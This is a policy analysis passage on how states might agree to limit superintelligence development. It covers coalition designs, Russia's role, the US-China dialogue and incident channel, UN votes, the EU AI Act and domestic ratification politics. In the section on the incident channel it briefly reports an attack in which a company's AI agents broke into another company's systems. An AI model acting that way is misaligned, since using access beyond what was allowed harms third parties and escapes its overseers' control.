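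| Club of American allies | Chip sales and the allies' own developers | China, Russia and many developing countries | Admitting states that accept its export rules |
| Middle powers without the two leaders | Their own developers and some chip supplies | The United States and China | Trade pressure that rises with membership |
| Near-universal UN treaty | Every state that ratifies | Nobody formally, but any power that refuses | Open to all from the start |

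MIRI and the AI Futures Project both want an agreement to start with the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues don't design a treaty, but they also conclude that the superpowers must work together to keep AI under human control. In response to doubts that such bitter rivals would cooperate, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that enemies have often joined forces against a greater danger. Russia and Japan fought on the same side in the First World War, nine years after fighting each other, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan.

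These cases show that states that hate each other can cooperate, but they are weak evidence that rivals could agree to limit AI development. Wartime allies faced an enemy that was already attacking, and each responded by arming itself. The United States and China would have to restrain themselves while remaining rivals, because of a threat that each might hope to control. MIRI concedes that superintelligence is not an external enemy like a hostile state and that some people doubt the threat is clear, but it expects the danger to become clearer.

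A club of allies would not have to trust Beijing, but most proposals for one aim to win the AI race. An essay from Forethought predicts that American companies will develop superintelligence and warns that the United States could come to produce 99 per cent of the world's output. It advises democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to help the United States, and to use its need for their help against China as leverage. Their bargaining position would be strong during the race but might vanish once it was won, so they would have to get what they wanted early.

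Katzke and Futerman present the United States as choosing between a US-led project and a control regime that includes China. A middle option would be for the United States and its allies to slow their own development and use their lead for safety work, if chip controls kept China far enough behind. But their developers would have to guard their models from theft, and China would have good reason to speed up its own chip industry. Such a club can gain time, but it cannot limit superintelligence for long without China.

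The third design starts without the United States or China. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that both have put national advantage ahead of cooperation on safety, which leaves the task to middle powers in Europe, Australia, Canada and parts of Asia. These countries could use the supply chain as leverage, and the Bennett School (2026) at the University of Cambridge is studying how small coalitions might do this at its choke points.

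Advocates of a middle-power treaty against superintelligence propose that it take effect once its members have at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have about 30 per cent of output but less than 10 per cent of the population, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join. Members would then restrict trade with outsiders, tightening the restrictions as the outsiders' AI projects became more dangerous, until one of the two leading AI powers preferred to join and the other was isolated.

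The United States could weaken this plan by bargaining with the members one at a time. Several of them depend on it for their defence, and each would be tempted to make a separate deal. Even a mild declaration is hard to agree on without the United States and China. At a summit on military AI in February 2026, only about a third of the countries present accepted a text on using AI in war, and according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe made some reluctant to sign joint agreements. A middle-power coalition looks more useful for demanding a say in a US-Chinese agreement than for forcing the two countries to make one. It would have the most influence while they were competing for its members' markets, a situation The Tribune also describes as India's opportunity.

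Supporters of a near-universal treaty care more about legitimacy. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that human rights law and the precautionary principle already legally oblige states to deal with the threat from AI. Under that principle, a lack of scientific certainty doesn't excuse inaction. The paper argues that universally agreed rules could ease the pressure on each state to race. The middle powers' appeal of September 2026 also seeks a UN body that could set standards and verify compliance.

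A universal treaty would give smaller states a say and make it harder to call the limit an imposition. It would probably also be slow and might attract signatures mainly from states with nothing to give up. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021. A UN treaty on superintelligence without the United States and China would likewise fail to bind the states with the most to give up. But if those two had already agreed between themselves, a UN treaty would be a sensible way to bring in everyone else. Small states would have more reason to accept it if they could change some of the rules.

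MIRI says membership should ideally at least match that of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. That treaty has 191 parties by the usual count, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and have nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined and built them anyway. The world has so far survived those four exceptions, but MIRI's plan doesn't rely on membership alone. If a state was credibly moving towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. A coalition able to do this would still need the consent of states that could retaliate militarily, though not of weak ones.

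### Russia as essential party and as spoiler

Russia appears to have too little compute to train a frontier model, though the public evidence is poor, so a US-Chinese agreement to limit AI development could probably begin without it. Russia's refusal to join would weaken the agreement very little in its first year or two.

That would change as training became cheaper. Russia has good mathematicians and programmers, and if the computing needed for training fell threefold each year, it might eventually need only dozens of smuggled chips to repeat work that now takes thousands. It could also shelter researchers or companies escaping the rules elsewhere. The coalition could threaten a small country that did this, but an attack on a Russian data centre would risk nuclear war. A long pause would therefore need Russia to take part, and Russia is likely to demand more in return for joining as other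 states notice this.

Until then, Russia matters mainly as a country that could undermine an agreement, and how much damage it could do depends on the agreement's design. Under a UN treaty whose penalties needed the Security Council's approval, Russia could veto them. In March 2024 it used its veto to end the work of the expert panel that monitored sanctions against North Korea. A US-Chinese pact could avoid the council by imposing its own export controls. It could also use Beijing's influence over Russia, which needs Chinese trade. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Russia was among the 29 founding members of that new Chinese-led body. A club of American allies would have neither advantage. Its members already sanction Russia heavily, so they have few penalties left to threaten and would have to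 offer Russia something instead.

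## What governments have accepted so far

By early December 2026, no state had accepted a binding international limit on AI development. Governments had agreed to many talks, and the United States and China planned a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The two countries had also made political statements about keeping humans in charge of weapons. The strongest binding rules that states share are in European Union law, but they don't limit how capable an AI system may be.

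| Level of commitment | What governments have accepted | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | A US-Chinese dialogue, a UN dialogue and scientific panel, summit declarations | No |
| Notifying | A planned US-Chinese channel for AI incidents | No |
| Notifying | Developers' reports of serious incidents under the EU's AI Act | Yes, in the EU |
| Restricting uses | US-Chinese understandings on human control of nuclear weapons (2024) and military decisions (2026) | No |
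| Restricting uses | EU bans on practices such as social scoring | Yes, in the EU |
| Limiting development | Nothing | – |

### The US-Chinese dialogue

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not make them regular. When Donald Trump visited Beijing two years later, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors, as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Rivals can agree on that fairly easily, because neither wants criminals to have its best models and the agreement doesn't require them to stop building those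 models.

Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced a more formal arrangement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a further exchange by November and a channel for AI incidents.

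The two governments used different names for the subject. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the presidents had agreed to use that term. The White House used it to mean AI in general, not systems far beyond human ability. The Chinese release, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), used "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying only that it respected the American wording. The difference hardly matters for a conversation, but an agreement to limit AI would need a shared definition of the systems it covered.

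China's account of the talks was also broader. According to War on the Rocks, it included a statement that AI must stay under human control and a suggestion that the two countries jointly prevent its misuse. Xi also said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. He was probably thinking of American chip controls.

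The incident channel is the only part of the September agreement that goes beyond talking. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. A prompt call between the two governments might clear up such a mistake. When Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, both knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but The Tribune points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the new channel or what each side would owe the other.

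The attack on Hugging Face, in which an American company's AI agents broke into another company's systems, shows why the definition of "incident" matters. If the term means harm to the other country, Washington might not have had to warn Beijing. If it includes any serious loss of control over an AI system, Washington would have had to report an embarrassing failure by a leading American developer. Each government would learn much more about the danger under the broader definition, but each also has more reason to resist it.

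The arrangement was still taking shape in November, six months after the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by Russian state media, quotes a speech in which Bessent said the United States had begun the work "by establishing a new dialogue with China" and was setting up the channel. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which would be useful because it would show each government what the other considers dangerous.

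### An unwritten understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China promised more cooperation on AI in its official account of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

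Bessent then described a more definite understanding to CNBC. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in any military decision involving AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This would restrict how both governments use AI if they honoured it, but neither included it in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's public remarks confirm the general principle of human control, but the military details come only from Bessent, an American official.

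Bessent's two phrases also differ in scope. If a ship's defences shot down an incoming missile without waiting for a person to approve, that would break a rule about any military decision, but perhaps not a rule about major military actions. TechRadar's *humans should always be involved in any military decisions made by AI* points out that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. They also haven't explained how they would monitor compliance. A foreign inspector could examine a drone without learning whether an officer studies each target for ten minutes or approves it in two seconds, and its owner could change the procedure after the inspector left.

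Both armed forces also have a reason to loosen the rule in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would still be involved, but might have little influence on the result.

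The United States and China had already made a narrower commitment in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their officials put that statement in writing, and it concerns one decision that very few people in each country can make. The 2026 understanding would cover far more weapons and decisions, but what either side has accepted is less certain.

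### Why Washington and Beijing are not slowing down

Trump's main public argument is that regulation would help China overtake the United States. "We are leading China, and all others," he wrote in September, as quoted in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Before Xi's visit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. He had recently asked American companies not to slow down, so he evidently meant that governments should leave the industry alone rather than freeze AI at its present level. After the visit he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

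Trump went further in Shenzhen, where he called AI "almost completely good" and opposed any form of "globalist regulation", according to VOA. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his message with Xi's. Bessent has added that American labs need to keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI.

These reasons would call for different responses. If Washington fears only that China would continue while America paused, reliable inspections could reduce that fear. But inspections would not persuade a president who thinks AI carries little risk and enormous benefits. He would race even if a rival had verifiably stopped, as in Roussel and colleagues' model.

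China objects mostly to the terms on which Americans propose to slow down. In his September essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for cooperation with China but wanted to keep restrictions on selling it advanced chips. China's foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposals a "Cold War playbook". Chinese officials also accuse the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly, and American officials accuse China of extracting capabilities from American models.

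The Soviet Union complained that the Baruch Plan would protect an American lead, and China makes a similar complaint about nuclear weapons today. It refuses three-way talks on reducing them because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that China has a little over 600 warheads, while the other two have more than 5,000 each. This ratio of about eight to one is not much larger than the American lead over China in compute, so China's refusal suggests that it would also resist a freeze on compute.

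None of this shows that Beijing would accept a limit on equal terms. Xi's calls for human control have committed China to very little, and The Tribune argues that Beijing is happy to sound responsible about governance without giving up any capability. But some people close to the Chinese government want more cooperation. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September that the need for it was growing.

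The United States is already trying to limit Chinese AI development without an agreement. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese organisations had been able to rent computing power in foreign data centres without buying the restricted hardware. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Washington can impose this restriction without accepting any on its own companies, which fits poorly with a dialogue about shared risks. Beijing could ask for the restriction to be lifted if the two ever negotiate a real limit.

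### Russia and the declaration in Shenzhen

For a few weeks in the autumn, Russia seemed likely to join a statement on AI in nuclear command. American, Chinese and Russian officials were discussing a joint commitment to limit AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti, citing the South China Morning Post. The commitment was on the draft agenda for a meeting between Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. Moscow was reportedly cautious because formal restrictions on nuclear command could limit its military freedom of action.

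A three-way commitment would have extended the Biden-Xi statement of 2024 to Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. In May, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had proposed widening that consensus to other nuclear powers, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. The three-way commitment would have been a modest restriction on use, which all three governments could have accepted without giving up any weapons or data centres.

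AI was dropped before the leaders' declaration of 19 November was published. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) describes the declaration's four points: reforming the United Nations, producing more fuel, reducing nuclear risks, and protecting state officials from international courts. All three governments published similar versions, which differ mainly in the order of the countries and leaders. The nuclear passage repeats a sentence from 1985, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks. Croucher's line-by-line commentary, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026), notes that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda.

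The governments have not explained why AI disappeared from the declaration. Moscow's caution is one likely reason, but the evidence is second-hand, and the United States had voted against a UN resolution on the same subject a year earlier. The declaration required very little of the three leaders. Putin acknowledged that it set no ambitious goals and said that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

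### Votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations, so a state can vote for one and ignore it. The votes still show which governments object even to a recommendation.

| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 79/239, December 2024 | AI in the military | 159 | 2 | 5 | For | Against |
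| Resolution 80/57, December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Against |
| Appointment of a scientific panel, February 2026 | AI outside the military | 117 | 2 | 2 | Against | For |

Mexico led the work on resolution 80/23, which calls for humans to keep control of nuclear command systems that contain AI. The United States voted against it, although it had said in 2022, along with Britain and France, that it would keep humans in control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. A government may be willing to announce a principle but unwilling to let other states dictate how to apply it. If so, a UN limit on AI development would meet much stronger resistance, because it would require governments to give up something they are building.

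Russia has opposed UN rules on military AI more consistently. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons. Russian diplomats argue that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons, and they prefer to discuss them in an expert group in Geneva that decides by consensus, which lets Russia block any result. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Russia also opposed creating supranational bodies to oversee the technology, a category that would include an international inspectorate with powers over data centres.

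The United States joined Russia in opposing the autonomous weapons resolution in 2025. American support had previously left Russia fairly isolated on the subject. With both opposed, a large majority of states can still pass resolutions but has little chance of changing what the most heavily armed states do.

Most governments find it easier to support research and discussion than limits on AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who publish assessments of AI's risks and opportunities but do not recommend policies. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing its members, and American diplomats called the panel an overreach by the UN. The dialogue is open to all UN members, and the resolution scheduled its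 first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

The panel could eventually help create the common knowledge of the risks that Abraham and colleagues consider necessary for cooperation, since a government is more likely to believe an international panel than a rival. According to The Tribune, the panel has already said that the Hugging Face attack exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards. But the resolution confines the panel to non-military AI, so it cannot properly assess the uses that make governments most reluctant to stop. This limit may explain why Russia was willing to support it.

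The UN's work on climate change shows how long it can take to get from a scientific panel to binding limits. Governments created the panel in 1988, signed a framework convention in 1992, and agreed on the first binding national emissions targets in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

### The Call for Control

Just before Xi's visit to Washington, a group of smaller powers asked for more than dialogue by launching *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* alongside the General Assembly's annual meeting in New York. The first signatories were 22 political leaders from the European Union and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

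According to the Tribune, they demand that companies publish safety protocols, and that governments require testing and outside review, develop common standards and report serious incidents to one another. They also demand that the UN consider creating a body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

That last proposal comes closer to limiting development than anything the United States and China have agreed to. It would require governments to say in advance which capabilities worry them, and to have someone check when a system acquires them. But governments would meet only after a system had crossed the threshold, and they could then let development continue. A cap like MIRI's, by contrast, would apply before training began.

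The United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and Britain did not sign, which limits what the signatories could do by themselves. South Korea's absence makes it especially hard to use the supply chain as leverage, because its companies make memory chips. The signatories can adopt the proposals on testing and incident reports at home, and may influence foreign companies that want to sell to their citizens, but they cannot verify what happens in an American or Chinese data centre without permission.

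### Summits and new organisations

Governments have found it easiest to sign general declarations. About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, though the United States and Britain refused. A year later, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration calling for secure and trustworthy AI. This time both the United States and China signed. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still sign because the declaration was voluntary and created no global authority.

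Both countries had declined to join the declaration on military AI the same month. It was also non-binding, but it drew far less support. Even when nobody could enforce a document, whether a government agrees to it seems to depend heavily on how close it comes to something that government already does or plans to do.

India has kept its options open. It didn't sign the Call for Control, although the text raises a concern India also has, about freezing the gap in capabilities. It belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates technology supply chains, but has stayed out of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China is setting up. The Tribune advises New Delhi to use the rivalry between Washington and Beijing to influence how they define incidents and capability thresholds, before the two settle the definitions between themselves.

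China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the new organisation in Shanghai in July 2025. He presented it as a way to coordinate AI rules and keep the technology from belonging only to a few countries and companies. This appeals to governments that want models, chips and training for their engineers. The organisation might later help distribute benefits under a limit, but its purpose so far is to spread AI, and its members don't have to stop developing it.

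African governments have mostly asked for access and investment. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, they endorsed a declaration proposing a $60 billion fund for African AI. Kenya's signature on the Call for Control shows that a government can want both investment and stronger safeguards. Combining the two would be harder if the safeguards made chips scarcer or delayed cheaper models.

The United Arab Emirates also signed the Call while planning some of the world's largest data centres. The Call includes requests for testing and incident reports but no limit on computing capacity, so signing it does not imply support for a freeze on compute.

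Latin American governments are divided. Mexico led the resolution on nuclear command, and Costa Rica and Spain jointly led the negotiations that created the UN panel, which Paraguay then opposed. In 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In July 2025, Brazil hosted a summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Russia, China and India. The group's leaders called for AI governance centred on the UN and stressed developing countries' access to the technology. Their statement shows that many governments can support a role for the UN in principle, but they would disagree much more about giving a UN body power to inspect them.

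### Rules that bind more than one state

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest binding example. It has banned practices such as social scoring in all 27 member states since February 2025. Since August 2025, it has also required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report major incidents to the European Commission. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is in this category.

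The EU AI Act's compute threshold is ten times MIRI's proposed ceiling. Developers may train models above it but must then meet additional safety requirements. The Act also exempts AI systems used only for military purposes. It shows that governments can write a compute threshold into binding law, but EU members already share courts and a common market. The United States and China have no such institutions to rely on if one accuses the other of cheating.

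The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and includes non-EU countries, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty legally binds states that ratify it and covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit compute or capability and does not cover national defence, so a government could build superintelligence while fully complying with it.

### A step towards limits, or a substitute

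The US-Chinese dialogue and incident channel are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to reduce secrecy and avoid accidental conflict. War on the Rocks distinguishes them from arms control because they do not restrain either country's AI or include verification. They might prepare the two governments to agree to a limit, or they might let leaders look responsible while development continues.

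Before the September summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi only needed to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Chinese experts have also recommended starting small. One at Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggested exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and ways to report incidents, as aisafetychina reported.

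The Cold War offers some support for this. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere less than two months later. In May 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent incidents at sea, and the next day they signed their first limits on strategic weapons. American leaders used the hotline to avoid misunderstandings during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two countries added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which from 2013 also handled computer-security crises.

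But the hotline probably did not cause the test ban. The two governments had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis had just badly frightened both. The strategic arms talks had been under way for more than two years when the naval agreement was signed. In both cases, the governments were already negotiating limits when they agreed to the confidence-building measures. The United States and China have not begun negotiating limits on AI.

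Confidence-building measures can also outlast the limits themselves, as direct lines between Washington and Moscow have outlasted New START. But they can be fragile too. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself, drawing attention away from their practical benefits.

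A few years of unproductive dialogue could also leave negotiators needing many more signatures, because more states become essential to an AI agreement as training gets cheaper. That is a reason to start talks on limits soon, but not to abandon the incident channel, which could prevent a war even if no limit ever follows.

The evidence up to early December fits the second reading better. The two governments have repeated their promise to talk, American officials have rejected slowing down, and the only three-way declaration dropped AI altogether. But it is still early, since the channel was announced barely ten weeks before and Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

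The first report of a serious AI incident from one rival government to another would be much better evidence of genuine concern than another summit statement. Suppose a Chinese laboratory lost control of an AI system and Beijing told Washington before American intelligence found out. Washington would have good reason to think Beijing's concern was genuine, because the disclosure would embarrass Beijing and reveal something about Chinese technology, and a government that only wanted to look responsible would be much less likely to make it.

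## Why a pact among elites may lack support at home

No legislature voted on the US-Chinese dialogue, the incident channel or the understanding on military AI. A few officials arranged them, and a few officials could drop them just as quietly. A limit on frontier AI would be a much bigger commitment, but the people who pressed for one in 2025 and 2026 were also mostly a small group of scientists, AI company employees and executives. The argument that such a group could not make a limit last goes like this:

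1. A limit costs something every year. Investors lose money, companies lose customers and everyone waits longer for better AI, while the benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen.
2. The limit has to last for years, and governments change in that time.
3. If officials, experts and companies make the deal among themselves, few voters think of it as theirs, so a politician who attacks it loses little.
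4. The companies that would lose most have the money and the organisation to fight it.

The deal therefore either fails to win ratification or falls to a later government.

Elections alone would put a long-term limit on AI development at risk. A twenty-year agreement would span five American presidential elections. If each winner has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the agreement, it has a 59 per cent chance of surviving all five. At 80 per cent, that chance falls to 33 per cent. It is less certain that voters would oppose a pact made by elites, because a deal negotiated by a few people can still be popular.

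### Two negotiations at once

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international bargaining as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other at one level, and at the other each has to win approval at home from a legislature, a party or whoever else can block the deal. A country's win-set is the set of deals that would win that approval, and two countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

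The US Constitution narrows the American win-set, the range of deals that could be ratified at home, because a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. Suppose negotiators could rate limits on AI from 0 to 100 for strictness, and each extra point lost one senator's vote. A limit of 49 would have a simple majority, but only a limit of 33 or less would have the 67 votes that a treaty needs in a full Senate. If China refused any limit below 40 because it would be exposed to an American breakout, the weakest deal it could accept would get 60 votes, and the treaty would fail. The Treaty of Versailles, which would have taken the United States into the League of Nations, also had a majority but not two thirds. In the final vote, in March 1920, senators supported it by 49 to 35, seven votes short of the number needed.

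Putnam called it involuntary defection when a government intends to keep its word but cannot get the deal approved. The other side may find this hard to tell from bad faith. A small win-set, meaning that few deals could win approval at home, can also help a negotiator, who can refuse a concession by pointing to the Senate. This works as long as the other side still prefers some deal to none.

A concession that persuades one country to join an agreement can reduce support for it in the other. Ending American chip controls might be one of the best ways to get China to accept a limit. But if 70 senators would vote for the limit by itself, and four of them would oppose any deal that gave China advanced chips, the concession would leave the treaty one vote short of the 67 it needs in a full Senate.

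A president can try an easier route than a treaty by asking both houses of Congress for ordinary majorities, as Richard Nixon did in 1972 for the first limits on strategic missiles. A president can also act alone, though this leaves fewer politicians committed to the result. Ratification does not guarantee that an agreement will last. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2, and thirty years later George W. Bush withdrew from it without asking the Senate.

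### How the United States left the Iran deal

In 2015 the United States, Iran and five other powers agreed to limit Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Barack Obama treated the agreement as a political commitment rather than a treaty, and made it without the Senate's consent. That September, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution rejecting it, two fewer than needed, so the deal went ahead with the support of only 42. Donald Trump, who had campaigned against it, withdrew the United States in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year.

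Polls gave mixed results on whether Americans supported the Iran nuclear deal. In July 2015, a Washington Post-ABC News poll that described the deal's terms found 56 per cent in favour. In September, a Pew Research Center poll that didn't describe them found only 21 per cent in favour, and many people had no opinion. Shortly before Trump withdrew, a CNN poll found that 63 per cent of Americans wanted to stay in the deal. Trump could ignore these supporters because few were likely to change their vote over the issue, while many opponents felt strongly about it. An AI limit with majority support could fail for the same reason.

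Some agreements have lasted for a while without ratification. In 1979, Jimmy Carter signed SALT II, a treaty limiting strategic arms. The Senate never voted on it, but the United States and the Soviet Union largely kept to its limits until 1986. Both governments found the limits useful, and neither had to close a growing industry to comply.

### Who is asking for limits

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) lists among its early supporters the right-wing commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and five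 Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter later reported over 50,000 signatories. Their unusually broad political range could help in a divided Senate, but signing an online statement takes little effort and does not commit anyone to defending a treaty ten years later.

The statement's signatories want "strong public buy-in" before anyone lifts the prohibition, but they don't require it before a government imposes one. They could reasonably argue that people need consent to risk everyone's lives, but not to prevent that risk. A government that imposed the prohibition would still need support from the people who had to give something up for it.

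The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for preparations to coordinate later, not for a slowdown now, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The letter, as quoted by Fortune (2026), says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and two of his co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, among the first signatories. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the signatories turned to Washington because no single company can risk slowing down alone.

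In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He proposed three steps:

- AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
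- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and he listed time for public debate as a benefit of slowing down. But he didn't want companies to wait for elected lawmakers to act. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that laws take time, so companies should voluntarily set standards together in the meantime.

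By November, Amodei had turned to legislation. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. A law would bind companies that don't share his views and would be harder to abandon than a promise. But Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He would therefore support some kinds of limit but oppose MIRI's draft, so people who talk about slowing down don't all support the same agreement.

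The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the most powerful signatories and requires the least. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* lists the signatories as Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor, and sets up an independent board committee to receive the reports. The companies choose their own auditors, and the accord doesn't prescribe a common method.

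Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord might be useful if the auditors' findings eventually inform a law, which it does not rule out. But it is a very weak foundation for an international limit, since a new president or chief executive could drop it without asking anybody.

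### Who is fighting them

Trump's resistance is the largest obstacle in the United States, and the industry that signed his accord is divided. Leading the Future, a network of political funds, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who later signed the accord for OpenAI. On the other side, in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and the Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar national campaign for regulation.

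These sums are large for politics, but a hundred million dollars is less than 0.04 per cent of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. If a treaty threatened a substantial part of that investment, companies could afford to spend many times these sums fighting it. Finke warns that after ratification they would also work to get the limit relaxed.

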